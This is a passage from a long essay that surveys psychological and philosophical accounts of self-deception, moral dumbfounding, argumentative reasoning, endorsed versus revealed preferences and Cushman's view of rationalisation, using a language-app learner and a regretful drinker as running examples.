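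Critics dispute the medical claim. Scott Alexander argued in *Contra Hanson on Medical Effectiveness* (2024) that trials of particular treatments and rising survival rates show that medicine works, and that experiments on insurance are not sensitive enough to detect the benefit. Hanson answered that he doubts the value of the extra care people buy when it is cheap, not the value of medicine as a whole. But there is evidence that extra care helps too. Even in the RAND experiment, free care lowered blood pressure among poorer patients who had started with high readings. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin (2021) studied letters that the US tax agency sent to 3.9 million randomly chosen households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance. The letters led some people to get insurance and, among people aged 45 to 64, prevented about one death over two years for every 1,648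 recipients. An experiment with a few thousand people would be too small to detect an effect of that size.

Even if much of the extra medical care is useless, it does not follow that people buy it to show that they care. Frightened patients often cannot tell a useful scan from a useless one, and doctors who earn money from each procedure have a reason to recommend more. Patients who refuse to pay for information about death rates may trust their surgeon, or may not want to think about dying.

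A daughter who demands another scan for her father may simply want him to live, even if people evolved to insist on visible care because it kept alliances strong. We can test for a hidden motive as we would with charity, by checking whether she demands less when nobody will know what she asked for.

### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

Jonathan Haidt applied a similar idea to morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that a moral judgment usually comes first, as a quick feeling that something is right or wrong, and that the person then looks for reasons to support it, as a lawyer does for a client.

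He called this the social intuitionist model. It is social because Haidt thinks that the reasons people give can change other people's minds by setting off new intuitions in them, and that simply learning what friends think can do the same. He allows that people can also reason their way to a new verdict alone, but thinks they seldom do. *The Righteous Mind* (2012) offers an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors lived among gossips who could ruin them, so defending their conduct mattered more than finding the truth about it.

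If this is right, refuting someone's reasons should usually not change their verdict. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) tested this with 30 students, in a study they never published in a journal. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it secret. Students who called this wrong tended to mention birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up their reasons but still called it wrong. Haidt reports that they would say something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He calls this moral dumbfounding.

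These students may have had reasons after all. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) found that people tended not to believe the siblings' behaviour was harmless, even though the story said it was. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on a moral rule, dumbfounding almost disappeared. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done something wrong, because they took a terrible risk, and many people may see Julie and Mark in the same way.

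Cillian McHugh, Marek McGann and colleagues (2020) replied that ticking a reason on a list does not show that the reason produced the verdict. They looked for people who also mentioned the reason without prompting and applied it consistently to other cases. Few did both when the reason was harm, and under this stricter standard some participants again counted as dumbfounded. So some people seem to hold moral verdicts they can't defend, although the original interviews probably made this look more common than it is.

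Who looks dumbfounded also depends on what counts as a reason. In notes on his own papers, Haidt describes a study with Matthew Hersh in which conservatives moralised sexual issues more than liberals and were more likely to become dumbfounded. The differences were largest on homosexuality and much smaller on consensual incest. The conservatives may have had stronger intuitions and so run out of arguments sooner. But someone who objects because of scripture or tradition has a reason, even if an interviewer would not accept it.

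The model also suggests that changing how people feel should change their verdicts. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, with participants judging wrongdoing more harshly when something unrelated, such as a bad smell, disgusted them. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) pooled such studies and found a very small average effect, which vanished when they corrected for unpublished failures. This removes some of the more striking evidence for Haidt's view but doesn't refute it, because people may be good at ignoring an irrelevant smell.

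Cordelia Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* raises a different problem. She argues that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgment, and that some automatic judgments come from earlier reasoning. Someone who gave up meat ten years ago after reading about farms may now feel disgust at the smell of bacon. An experimenter who met them now would see an instant verdict followed by reasons, and miss the reasoning that came first.

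### Reasons that other people can check

Dan Sperber, whose work on Wason's cards cast doubt on the cheat detector, developed the remaining theory with Mercier. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) start from the fact that people often reason badly alone, mostly finding support for what they already think. This is strange if reasoning evolved to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions. They propose instead that it evolved for argument, so that people could persuade others with reasons and judge the reasons others give them.

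Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which leaves them open to lies and mistakes. Distrusting everyone would protect them, but they would learn very little. Arguments help because a listener can check them without having to trust the speaker. If a hunter reports that the herd has gone north and a companion doubts him, the hunter can point to the tracks, and the companion can see for himself whether they lead north. Both are better off, so selection could favour the abilities to give and assess reasons. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber add that people also use reasons to justify their conduct and protect their reputations, which brings their view closer to the press-secretary image.

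Their theory would explain why people favour their own side when they reason. In a dispute, each person can concentrate on their own side because somebody else will argue the other. They can also be lazy, offering the first argument that comes to mind and improving it only if the listener objects. But the theory predicts that people will be much more careful when they judge others' arguments, since a bad one could mislead them. It therefore also predicts that people will reason better in groups that disagree than they do alone, as they do on Wason's card task.

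Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2016), a team that included Mercier, compared how people make arguments with how they judge them. Participants solved short logic problems and explained their answers. They then read what they took to be other people's answers and explanations, but for one problem the researchers showed them their own. About half failed to notice. More than half of those people rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. Apparently they could have spotted the flaw earlier, but did not look for it while they knew the argument was theirs.

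According to the introduction to Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2011), Haidt told a seminar that psychology departments all over the country should put up the paper's abstract. His enthusiasm is understandable, since under both his theory and the argumentative theory, people reasoning alone are poor judges of their own case.

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), Jonathan Evans grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences. Biologists call such a shift in a trait's use exaptation. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Someone choosing between two jobs may argue for each in turn, using a skill that evolved for debating other people. If Evans is right, we can't judge how useful reasoning is to someone thinking alone by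 why it first evolved.

Mercier and Sperber also note that their theory makes a prediction about its own success. If scientists judge one another's arguments well, wrong theories should gradually disappear, so theirs should win if it is right. They say they are hopeful (Mercier and Sperber, 2019).

### What happens when someone has a good argument

Suppose a friend shows the learner the State Department's figure for Mandarin and explains that the app will never lead to conversation. Mercier and Sperber would expect a good argument to have some effect, even if the learner had spent two years finding excuses for the app. Kurzban could expect the learner to agree and still open the app at nine o'clock. Haidt's theory is about moral judgment, but if we extend it to this case, the friend's disappointment should matter more than the arithmetic. Von Hippel and Trivers would expect a learner who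 often boasts to others about their Chinese to overestimate it more than one who studies in secret.

The two accounts conflict more deeply over who benefits. Von Hippel and Trivers think that self-deception helps speakers at their listeners' expense, whereas Mercier and Sperber think that listeners must usually gain from arguments, or they would have stopped listening. Both could be partly right, because self-deceivers may depend on most confident people having good grounds for confidence, just as forgers depend on most banknotes being genuine.

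The rationalising claim has two parts. Mercier and Sperber largely accept the first, that a person reasoning alone mainly produces justifications. They have much less reason to accept the second, that reasoning seldom determines what people do, because one person's justification can give someone else a reason to act differently. The table lists findings that would force each theory's defenders to give something up.

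| Theory | Finding that would count against it | What its defenders would have to retract |
|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | When listeners know the speaker and can check the facts, sincere exaggerators persuade no better than deliberate ones | That self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others |
| Uninformed press secretary | People make the same flattering mistakes in private choices as in public statements, and act no differently when nobody can find out | That better-informed parts of the mind guide behaviour towards hidden social goals |
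| Social intuitionist model | People reasoning alone often change their moral verdicts, and do so for good arguments much more than for equally emotional bad ones | That private reasoning seldom changes a moral judgment |
| Argumentative theory | People judge others' arguments as carelessly as their own, and reason no better after debating with people who disagree | That reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, and that its biases suit that purpose |

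## The case for following the goals people endorse

Vanity and fun may well have kept the learner opening the app. A learner who accepts this can still ask whether vanity and fun are worth two more years. Writers who side with explicit goals think this is the question that matters, and that evidence about past behaviour cannot answer it.

### A vehicle with plans of its own

Keith Stanovich, who helped popularise the labels System 1 and System 2, argues for this position on evolutionary grounds in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of animals as robots that carry genes from one generation to the next. Loosely speaking, something is in the genes' interest if it helps them spread. Usually it is also good for the animal, since a dead animal leaves no more offspring, but not always. A honeybee that stings a bear dies, but the sting may help its genes spread by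 protecting relatives in the hive that carry copies of them.

Stanovich thinks people, unlike bees, can object to this arrangement. He describes the quick, automatic parts of the mind as on a short leash, because they respond to particular triggers in ways that helped our ancestors. Reflective thought is on a long leash, like a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach the vehicle, so engineers can't steer it round every rock. They have to give it general aims and let it work out the details. A vehicle that can plan like this might also plan for things its makers never intended.

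To do the same, a person has to notice that a goal is optional. Looking back on the book in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich calls the necessary skill decoupling. Someone who decouples imagines having a goal they don't have and reasons about what would follow. A smoker might imagine not wanting cigarettes, and find that they would prefer not to want them. A craving can lead the smoker to buy cigarettes, but this comparison takes reasoning, so Stanovich thinks only reflection can reveal when a person's automatic motives are working against them.

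Stanovich's favourite evidence supports his argument less than it seems to. Prospect's review of the book picks out contraception, but a couple who use it are still acting on an evolved motive and frustrating only its function. Stanovich needs a case like the review's other example, in which someone means to resist a chocolate bar and buys it anyway. Genes hardly matter in that case, because in a city full of food perhaps neither eating the chocolate nor resisting it improves anyone's reproductive success. The conflict is between two things the person wants, and we cannot tell from the evolutionary history of those wants which should win.

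Stanovich also recognises that explicit goals have outside sources. Ideas spread from mind to mind, and some spread because they are catchy, whether or not they help the people who hold them. Dawkins called such units of culture memes. The learner, for example, may have picked up the wish to speak Chinese from a magazine profile of a successful banker. In her review, Susan Blackmore sums up Stanovich's view as one vehicle, the person, caught between two replicators, genes and memes. Stanovich's remedy is to examine ambitions as critically as cravings. This is sensible, but it means that being able to state a goal is not enough to make it a person's own.

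### The steps people skip

Someone who pursues a stated goal badly for years may still want it. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon (2010) discusses an aspiring comedian who wants nothing else in life and prepares by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. She thinks we don't need a hidden motive to explain his behaviour, any more than we need a fear of success to explain why an eight-year-old fails a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong, and nothing guides the child to the right ones.

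Salamon lists things that would help people reach their goals and that they do not do automatically:

- ask what they are trying to achieve;
- ask how they could tell if they had achieved it, and how to track progress;
- become really curious about anything that would help;
- gather that information, for example by asking how other people managed it;
- test many methods, including unfamiliar ones, and keep track of which work;
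- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best;
- check that the goal is really theirs, and settle doubts about it in advance;
- use their surroundings and company to keep themselves motivated.

The learner could have defined success as a ten-minute chat with a stranger. One attempt after six months would then have exposed the app.

Salamon's explanation is that people are much better at reasoning in words than at being motivated by those words. She knows that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her and that ice cream is unhealthy, but this doesn't automatically change what frightens or attracts her. She thinks practice can, such as walking across the glass many times. She guesses, without offering data, that perhaps 5 percent of people could see the point of her list once someone showed it to them. A reader objected that most of the list is standard advice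 in business and self-help books. Salamon agreed, but answered that people still don't follow it without training. Experiments would be needed to show whether such training works.

Salamon's account casts doubt on Pinsof's test, by which people want something only if they learn how to get it and take it when they can. If people are unsystematic about everything, failing the test is weak evidence about what they want. chrislakin replies to Salamon that people who say they want to get fit, but stick to exercise that is fun and sociable, may actually be after fun and company. But some of Salamon's examples are hard to explain this way. Many people who type for hours a day use two fingers and never try a typing course, and nobody admires them for it. People also spend their Saturdays trying to enjoy themselves without checking which of their usual pastimes they enjoy.

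We could decide between the two readings by looking at how people pursue admiration. If the learner knows which friends are impressed by the streak and mentions it only to them, but has never looked up how anyone learns Chinese, that would favour Pinsof's reading. If the learner mentions it to everyone, whether or not it impresses them, they are probably just unstrategic. Salamon could accept that people are somewhat more strategic about winning admiration than about learning, because she blames the problem on the lack of any strong evolutionary or cultural pressure towards effective methods, and such pressure may well have existed for winning admiration.

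Salamon assumes that people care about their stated goals, and shows that a poor record of pursuing a goal is weak evidence that someone doesn't care about it. She does not argue that stated goals deserve priority.

### Two descriptions of one drinker

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks many such goals are insincere. He argued on Econlib in 2007 that much talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks, and who sincerely prefers drinking to keeping them. The man can carry on drinking whatever he says, but people are horrified if he admits his preference and give him some pity if he calls himself a fool.

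In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Scott Alexander (2009) calls this the Cynic's theory. He contrasts it with the Naive theory, on which the man really wants to stop but something unconscious takes over his actions. Alexander once found the Cynic's theory plausible, but he had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which makes little sense if he only wanted to look hard-working. Dieters don't bring out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone either, or they feel guilty if they do.

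The Cynic can answer that the drinker has fooled himself too, since people are more convincing when their remorse is sincere. Alexander thinks the two theories are then equivalent, because on both the conscious mind controls what the man says and the unconscious mind controls what he does. The Naive theorist calls the conscious preference real and the unconscious one an intruder, and the Cynic does the reverse. Alexander suspects that economists favour the Cynic because they study purchases, while philosophers may favour the Naive theory because they spend their time on conscious thought.

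The labels matter in politics. Alexander describes a wealthy woman who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but won't give up her fuel-hungry SUV and seldom sorts her rubbish. A Cynic might say that she doesn't care about the environment and that her vote is for show. On the Naive theory, she cares but lacks the willpower, so the tax would help her do what she can't manage alone.

The equivalence depends on the conscious mind controlling only words. Alexander's own evidence suggests that it also controls some actions, because he secretly tried to stop procrastinating and some of his attempts worked. If a conscious wish sometimes changes what a person does, the theories make different predictions. If the drinker were offered, in complete privacy, a free pill that removes the craving, we would expect him to take it if he wants to stop and can't, but not if his regret only serves to win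 sympathy. The two theories are equivalent only for someone whose regret is sincere but never affects anything he does, and we don't know how many such people there are.

### A gun to the head

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain choices by preferences (what people want) and constraints (what they can do). Caplan argues that physical illness mostly tightens constraints, whereas most mental illness consists of unusual preferences. His test for telling them apart is whether incentives alone can change the behaviour. A paralysed man cannot walk even at gunpoint, but an alcoholic who stops drinking at gunpoint was able to stop all along and preferred not to.

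Real incentives are milder, but Caplan reports that they often work. Demand for hard drugs falls when the price rises, and many heavy users will abstain for a moderate payment.

Caplan also points out that few people pay for help with self-control. The website stickK lets users pledge money that they lose if they break a resolution. In 2014 he wrote for Econlib that users had about $17 million at stake, which he thought impressive for a start-up but an abject failure by national standards. He argues in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that the company would be a giant if people were really at war with themselves. Alexander had already replied that the urge that keeps a man drinking can also keep him from signing up. That is a fair answer, but Caplan's opponents still need other evidence that the conflict is real.

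In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), Alexander objected that the line between preferences and constraints is blurred. In his example, Alice has depression and Bob has flu, and both miss work, lie in bed and wish they could do more. Caplan answered that flu also reduces what Bob can do, such as how much weight he can lift. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander replied with the example of shingles, a viral infection that can cause terrible itching. When he had it, he couldn't stop scratching, but he would have sat on his hands at gunpoint, so by Caplan's test his illness was a new preference for scratching.

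Compulsive disorders show the problem more clearly. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands fifty times a day, hate doing it, and think it pointless. They could probably stop at gunpoint, so under the test, the washing counts as something they prefer. In the discussion below Alexander's 2009 essay, one reader defended Caplan's view by suggesting that perhaps such people want to be unusually certain that their hands are clean. Others with experience of the disorder disagreed. One described having to touch a red dish when leaving by the back door in case their mother died, despite knowing that the dish made no difference. But the defence fits some cases. Alexander, who has the disorder himself, could stop worrying about a locked door if he had a written note that he trusted. Even if a wish for certainty explains every ritual, a person may still want to be rid of that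 wish.

Alexander therefore divides preferences into goals, which people endorse, and urges, which they would rather not have. He uses a simple model based on lamprey research to explain how the two compete. In the model, different parts of the brain propose actions and the strongest proposal wins. He doesn't claim the model is literally true of humans, and its numbers are invented.

A man's wish to work and look after his family has a strength of 100, and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. A drug lowers the urge to 180. Sober friends add 20 to the wish, therapy adds 10, and his boss's threat to sack him adds 20, which brings it to 150. He deposits $20,000 that he will lose if he drinks, and reads a book about self-control. Each adds 20, which brings the wish to 190, so he stays sober. Then a friend dies, which raises the urge to 200, and he drops out of his support group,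 which lowers the wish to 170, so he drinks again.

Threatening a drinker with a gun would work because it would give him a much stronger incentive to stay sober. It would work equally well on a man who loved drinking and had no regrets. The test shows that a drinker could stop if the stakes were high enough, but not whether he wants to have the desire to drink.

Caplan accepts that people often wish for different preferences, but denies that this makes them ill. He suggests that many gay teenagers would take a pill that changed whom they were attracted to, but that this doesn't show they are sick. Alexander agrees that disease can't be defined as having urges one doesn't endorse. His examples include gay people in strict religious communities, and someone of normal weight who resents a normal appetite because they want to look like a supermodel. These examples are also awkward for him because,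 in each, the endorsed goal may be what is making the person miserable.

### Bargaining with an urge

Alexander ended his 2009 essay by siding with the conscious mind. He argued that it is potentially rational and has moral views and experiences, while the unconscious mind has none of these, so what the unconscious mind thinks doesn't matter.

In a comment, Robin Hanson denied siding with the unconscious mind and called for a compromise between the conflicting parts of oneself. He had recently made the same case to several people at a meeting, but they all preferred "vigilant internal war".

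Another objection was that Alexander was letting his conscious mind judge its own case. He replied that all his beliefs, including his belief in evolution, reach him through his conscious mind, so the complaint would defeat any argument. He also said that a supposedly haunted house frightens him even though he knows ghosts don't exist, and that he is afraid to ask a woman out even though he knows she can do nothing worse than refuse. Such fears may have made sense for his ancestors. He also feels more concern for one photogenic American than for a starving Ethiopian, a preference he would not respect in anyone else.

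His reply about circularity is good, but he picked the examples. Someone else could list times when a feeling was right, such as a woman's unease about a driver who turns out to be dangerous.

Alexander later defended his position by asking whether an urge is a preference at all. Suppose a dieter is tempted by a cookie on the table. If the cookie weren't there but a button could teleport one from the shop into the dieter's stomach, Alexander thinks the dieter would feel no urge to press it. The dieter would welcome a button that removed the craving. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, on the other hand, would press a button that made him one, refuse to press a button that removed the ambition, and be angry if someone distracted him until he missed the application deadline. Alexander compares bargaining with the craving to bargaining with a tornado because the craving, unlike the boy's ambition,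 doesn't keep steering towards the same result when circumstances change.

Readers soon found urges that behave more like the ambition. For example, a person who craves heroin will think up new ways to get it. One reader avoided anti-procrastination techniques for fear that they might work. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple.

Compromising with an urge also doesn't require that the urge be able to keep promises. Alexander compared urges to wildfires, which foresters manage by letting some burn. The learner could keep using the app on the sofa and book a tutor on Saturdays, without negotiating with the urge. Another commenter suggested finding out what a habit provides and looking for a better way to get it. A learner who mostly wants company, for example, might join a conversation group. As practical advice, this is close to what Hanson wants, but he and Alexander still disagree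 about whether satisfying an unendorsed urge is good in itself or only useful for avoiding inner conflict.

### Does endorsement make a want one's own?

Stanovich's idea that people can prefer not to have their preferences comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* explains. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. A first-order desire need not be base or impulsive; it can be a desire to visit a sick aunt.

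Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other also has conflicting desires but does not care which one prevails, and Frankfurt calls this person a wanton. Both take the drug, but only the first can say that it happened against their will, because only the first wanted to act on the other desire. On this view, we cannot learn everything about what people want from what they do.

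A thought experiment from an online discussion of human desires makes the same point. Suppose you learn that aliens are controlling part of your brain with lasers, so that many of your seemingly random actions subtly promote an invasion of Moldova. You have never wanted an invasion, and imagining one gives you no pleasure. It would be odd to conclude that you care about invading Moldova and should pursue it.

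So a person's behaviour can reliably promote an outcome they don't want in any ordinary sense. But the learner enjoys praise, whereas nobody in the story enjoys the thought of an invasion. Someone who discovers a hidden wish for praise has found something that already matters to them, even if they are ashamed of it.

We can also change the story so that the lasers make you endorse the invasion. You now want it, want to want it, and feel proud of your resolve. Few people would say this makes the aim your own, so endorsement doesn't seem to be enough. Gary Watson raised a related problem for Frankfurt in 1975. A second-order desire is just another desire, and a person could be as indifferent to which second-order desire wins as the wanton is to which craving wins. Frankfurt later replied that the person must be wholehearted, which roughly means being satisfied with a desire and having no wish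 to change it, but victims of the altered lasers would meet that condition too.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses a more troubling example, because the feeling the person doesn't endorse is the better guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed his town's morality and believes helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways ask about his companion, he finds he can't do it and lies to protect him. Afterwards he decides he is too weak to do right.

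Frankfurt's standard seems to count Huck's desire to turn Jim in as his own, but not his loyalty to Jim. Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that Huck deserves credit for not turning Jim in. During their weeks on the raft, Huck has heard Jim's hopes and fears and come to see him as a person much like himself. His reluctance is a response to those facts, though he could not have said so.

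She makes a similar point about self-interest. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but once she starts, she becomes restless and sad. These feelings respond to good reasons for her to leave, but she doesn't recognise them as reasons, and when she finally quits she calls herself lazy. We could easily have thought that Emily, like the comedian, had a good goal and was failing to pursue it.

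This doesn't support trusting feelings in general. If Huck had believed in equality and flinched at sitting next to Jim, we would want him to act on his principle. Whether to trust an impulse depends on whether it responds to anything the person has reason to care about, which we can often check. Emily's gloom should lift if she moves to work that suits her. An urge to close a door 82 times does not go away when the door is shut. The learner's reluctance to book a tutor might reflect shyness, which should fade after a few lessons, or a growing suspicion that they don't care much about Chinese, which probably won't.

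### Which better-informed self?

Huck would presumably endorse helping Jim if he knew more and thought clearly about slavery. A defender of endorsed goals can therefore count only the preferences a person would have after informed reflection. This accounts for Huck's case and probably Emily's. It also changes the advice, because the goals people state today may differ from those they would endorse after such reflection.

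The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this move in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). One of his worries is that a person has no single idealised self. People can become wiser and better informed in many ways, and these may lead to different values. A version of the learner who starts by reading how many hours Chinese takes may switch to Spanish. Another who spends a month with friends in Taipei and then reads the figures may decide the hours are worth it. Both end up knowing the same facts. To say which of them speaks for the learner, we have to choose between routes, and the learner's present values will influence that choice.

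Carlsmith also asks why someone should obey an idealised self whose values have become alien to them. A person who loves their family would be right to hesitate if told that, after a thousand years of reflection, they would care only about mathematics. He still thinks it is useful to imagine what one would conclude with more knowledge, but that people would still have to decide what to value.

The difficulty is smaller in ordinary life. If every plausible version of a smoker wants to quit, however each got their information, it hardly matters which version has authority. Many everyday conflicts may be like this, though the learner's conflict apparently isn't.

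### What the facts can settle

If we could follow Caplan's drinker everywhere, we could see whether he pours bottles away when nobody will know, whether he takes the pill in private, and whether he says the same thing on a sober Monday morning as he does to his wife. We could also find out whether he still enjoys drinking. Caplan is right about him if his regret vanishes whenever he is alone, but wrong if he keeps trying to quit in secret and failing, because no social reward explains that effort.

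He might also fall between these cases. He writes in a private diary that he wishes he were a better father, and he means it. But for twenty years he has also enjoyed every drink and left the pill in the drawer. The Cynic and the Naive theorist could agree on all these facts and still disagree about what he really wants.

A shop deciding how much whisky to order can ignore the man's diary, but his brother has to consider it when deciding whether to hide the bottles. The brother must judge whether a sincere wish that has never changed anything gives him the right to interfere with a pleasure the man chooses every night. Watching the man for another twenty years wouldn't answer that question.

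## The case that motives and reasons inform each other

Some psychologists and philosophers think people work out what they want partly by noticing what they do, and that their conclusions then change what they do next. They doubt that the drinker's real preference is found only in what he does, as the Cynic assumes, or only in what he consciously wants, as the Naive theorist assumes.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

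Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020) begins with the cases of rationalisation that are hardest to explain, in which people come to believe things that don't seem to help them. Gamblers, for example, think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it. It is easier to explain why people tell others flattering stories about themselves, since doing so can make them look good.

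Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant sense of conflict between what people think and what they have done, which they relieve by changing what they think. Cushman accepts that the feeling exists, but compares this explanation to saying that people eat because they are hungry, since neither explains why the feeling evolved.

His answer starts from the fact that much behaviour does not come from reasoning. Natural selection shaped people's instincts, reward and punishment train their habits, and cultural evolution favours norms that work, so people who follow their instincts, habits and norms usually do something sensible. But these supply only a push towards an action, which reasoning can't use because it works with beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be. People can supply what reasoning needs by asking which beliefs and desires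 would have justified the action, and then adopting them.

Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. After pulling back, the infant may conclude that they are, or start wanting to avoid them. Cushman calls the new belief a "useful fiction". It doesn't explain the movement, which was instinctive, but it is true. An older child who has the belief can also keep a baby brother away from the stairs, which the instinct would never have prompted.

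Cushman gives a similar example about norms. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who had followed the taboo without knowing why might infer that the seafood is dangerous, and then decide not to give it to a sick relative either. However, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out in a commentary published with Cushman's article that most of the women told interviewers they already believed the food could harm their babies, so the example illustrates how the process would work without showing that it happened.

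Habits can also preserve information that a person has forgotten. Someone may forget what a colleague did years ago and still feel uneasy around him. Information can also move from reasoning to habit. A skier who has walked down a course can rehearse it in her hotel room until she makes the turns without thinking. Cushman calls these transfers representational exchange, and regards rationalisation as one kind. In his view, people need both habits and reasoning because habits are quick but rigid, while reasoning is slow but can handle new situations.

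### What an action is evidence of

Cushman describes the inference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The left side is the probability that someone has certain beliefs and desires, given their action. It is proportional to how likely a person with those beliefs and desires would be to act that way, multiplied by how plausible the beliefs and desires were beforehand (the prior). The prior rules out silly explanations. A woman's recoil from a snake would make sense if she believed that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows, but she already knows that animals can't use crossbows. Cushman thinks that simpler mental processes may give roughly the same results, not that people do this arithmetic in their heads.

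The formula gives the belief a reasonable person would have held. Adopting that belief also requires assuming that whatever caused the action was responding to the facts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an acquaintance is untrustworthy, and then notices that they have been avoiding him. Suppose also that there was an 80 percent chance they would avoid him if he were untrustworthy, and a 20 percent chance if he were not.

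- The probability that he is untrustworthy and they avoided him is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
- The probability that he is trustworthy and they avoided him is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Avoidance therefore had a total probability of 0.50, of which 0.40 comes from cases where he is untrustworthy. The belief that he is untrustworthy should rise to 0.40/0.50, or 80 percent.

Now suppose they avoided him only because his desk is next to a noisy printer. They would have avoided him just as often if he were honest, so the belief should stay at 50 percent. The method is only as reliable as the habit, so someone who avoids him because of a prejudice against his accent, and mistakes this for good instincts, will talk themselves into distrusting him even if he is honest.

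Cushman suggests that people have a partial safeguard because they can ignore reactions they recognise as mistakes. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake needn't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. But this helps only if people can tell that the reaction was a mistake, which is harder when the reaction comes from prejudice.

The Chinese learner has opened the app on some seven hundred evenings. This habit is poor evidence that the app is teaching them Chinese, because the streak and the praise would have brought them back just as reliably if it taught them very little. It is better evidence that they like short puzzles and a little admiration. On Cushman's account, a learner who draws this conclusion may be forming a new desire rather than uncovering an old one. They can then use that desire in planning, perhaps by joining a class with weekly quizzes and an encouraging teacher.

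### How errors spread

The same process can spread mistakes. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz imagines a scientist who won't change a failing research programme and tells herself that her critics can't understand such original ideas. Once she believes this, she may stick to the programme even when it threatens her career. A bad decision has given her a false belief, which may lead to more bad decisions.

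Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka worry that the process could reinforce itself. In their example, a dog owner walks along the road instead of the river, and concludes that the river must be frightening. The next day the new fear adds to the original impulse, and the owner avoids the river again and has to explain this with a stronger fear. The same thing can happen with the acquaintance. If the person treats a second day of avoiding him as fresh evidence, their belief rises from 80 percent to 94, and after a third day to more than 98. But the later days add no new evidence, because the same habit caused all three, and a careful reasoner would count it only once. Cushman's response to the commentaries does not explain what would make ordinary people do so.

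Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg point out that habits and norms are least reliable where people get little feedback. A commuter soon discovers a bad route to work, but people save for retirement only once. In their example, a worker sees older colleagues saving little and rationalises doing the same, even though those colleagues have more generous pensions. Cushman concedes that instincts, norms and habits now go out of date faster than they did when rationalisation evolved, so people may give them too much weight. He suggests that the mind may correct for this by adjusting how much it relies on each source in present circumstances, but he leaves this question for further research.

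Even a reliable process might not give people what they want. When Cushman says that rationalising improves desires, he means it makes them better at promoting reproductive success. A true belief about heights is useful whatever a person's goals are, but a desire that favours reproduction may not serve those goals. Jesse Graham asks whether a nation at war should adopt the view that its enemies are evil. That view might help its people fight together and survive, yet be false and lead to atrocities. Cushman agrees that what is good for fitness may be morally wrong.

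### Reasons that come before the act

Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel think Cushman has described an unusual kind of rationalisation. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that anyone so careless shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Dana finds her reasons before she acts, and might not have kept the money without them. If a friend refutes one reason, she will probably find another, because neither is why she kept it.

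Cushman accepts that this happens. In his response, he distinguishes self-serving rationalisation, which makes people look better to themselves or others, from "self-benefitting" rationalisation, which improves their reasoning. He leaves open whether one mental mechanism produces both. If it does, people may find it hard to tell which they are doing, and Dana may mistake her excuses for insight.

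We also don't know how common useful rationalisation is. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another, such as Greece over Thailand. Tom Stafford notes that this changed their ratings by only about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that the supposed choice was random, so a sensible person should have learned almost nothing from it. His formula does imply this, but then the experiment isn't evidence that rationalisation improves beliefs, because any change in the ratings was a mistake.

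Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle propose a more direct test. If Cushman is right, people who rationalise their past actions more should make better plans, and so should people trained to do it. Saxe and Nettle mention some encouraging evidence from cognitive behavioural therapy, which may teach something similar and can improve problem-solving. But people who repeatedly go over their past actions tend to be depressed and anxious, so rationalising more does not always help.

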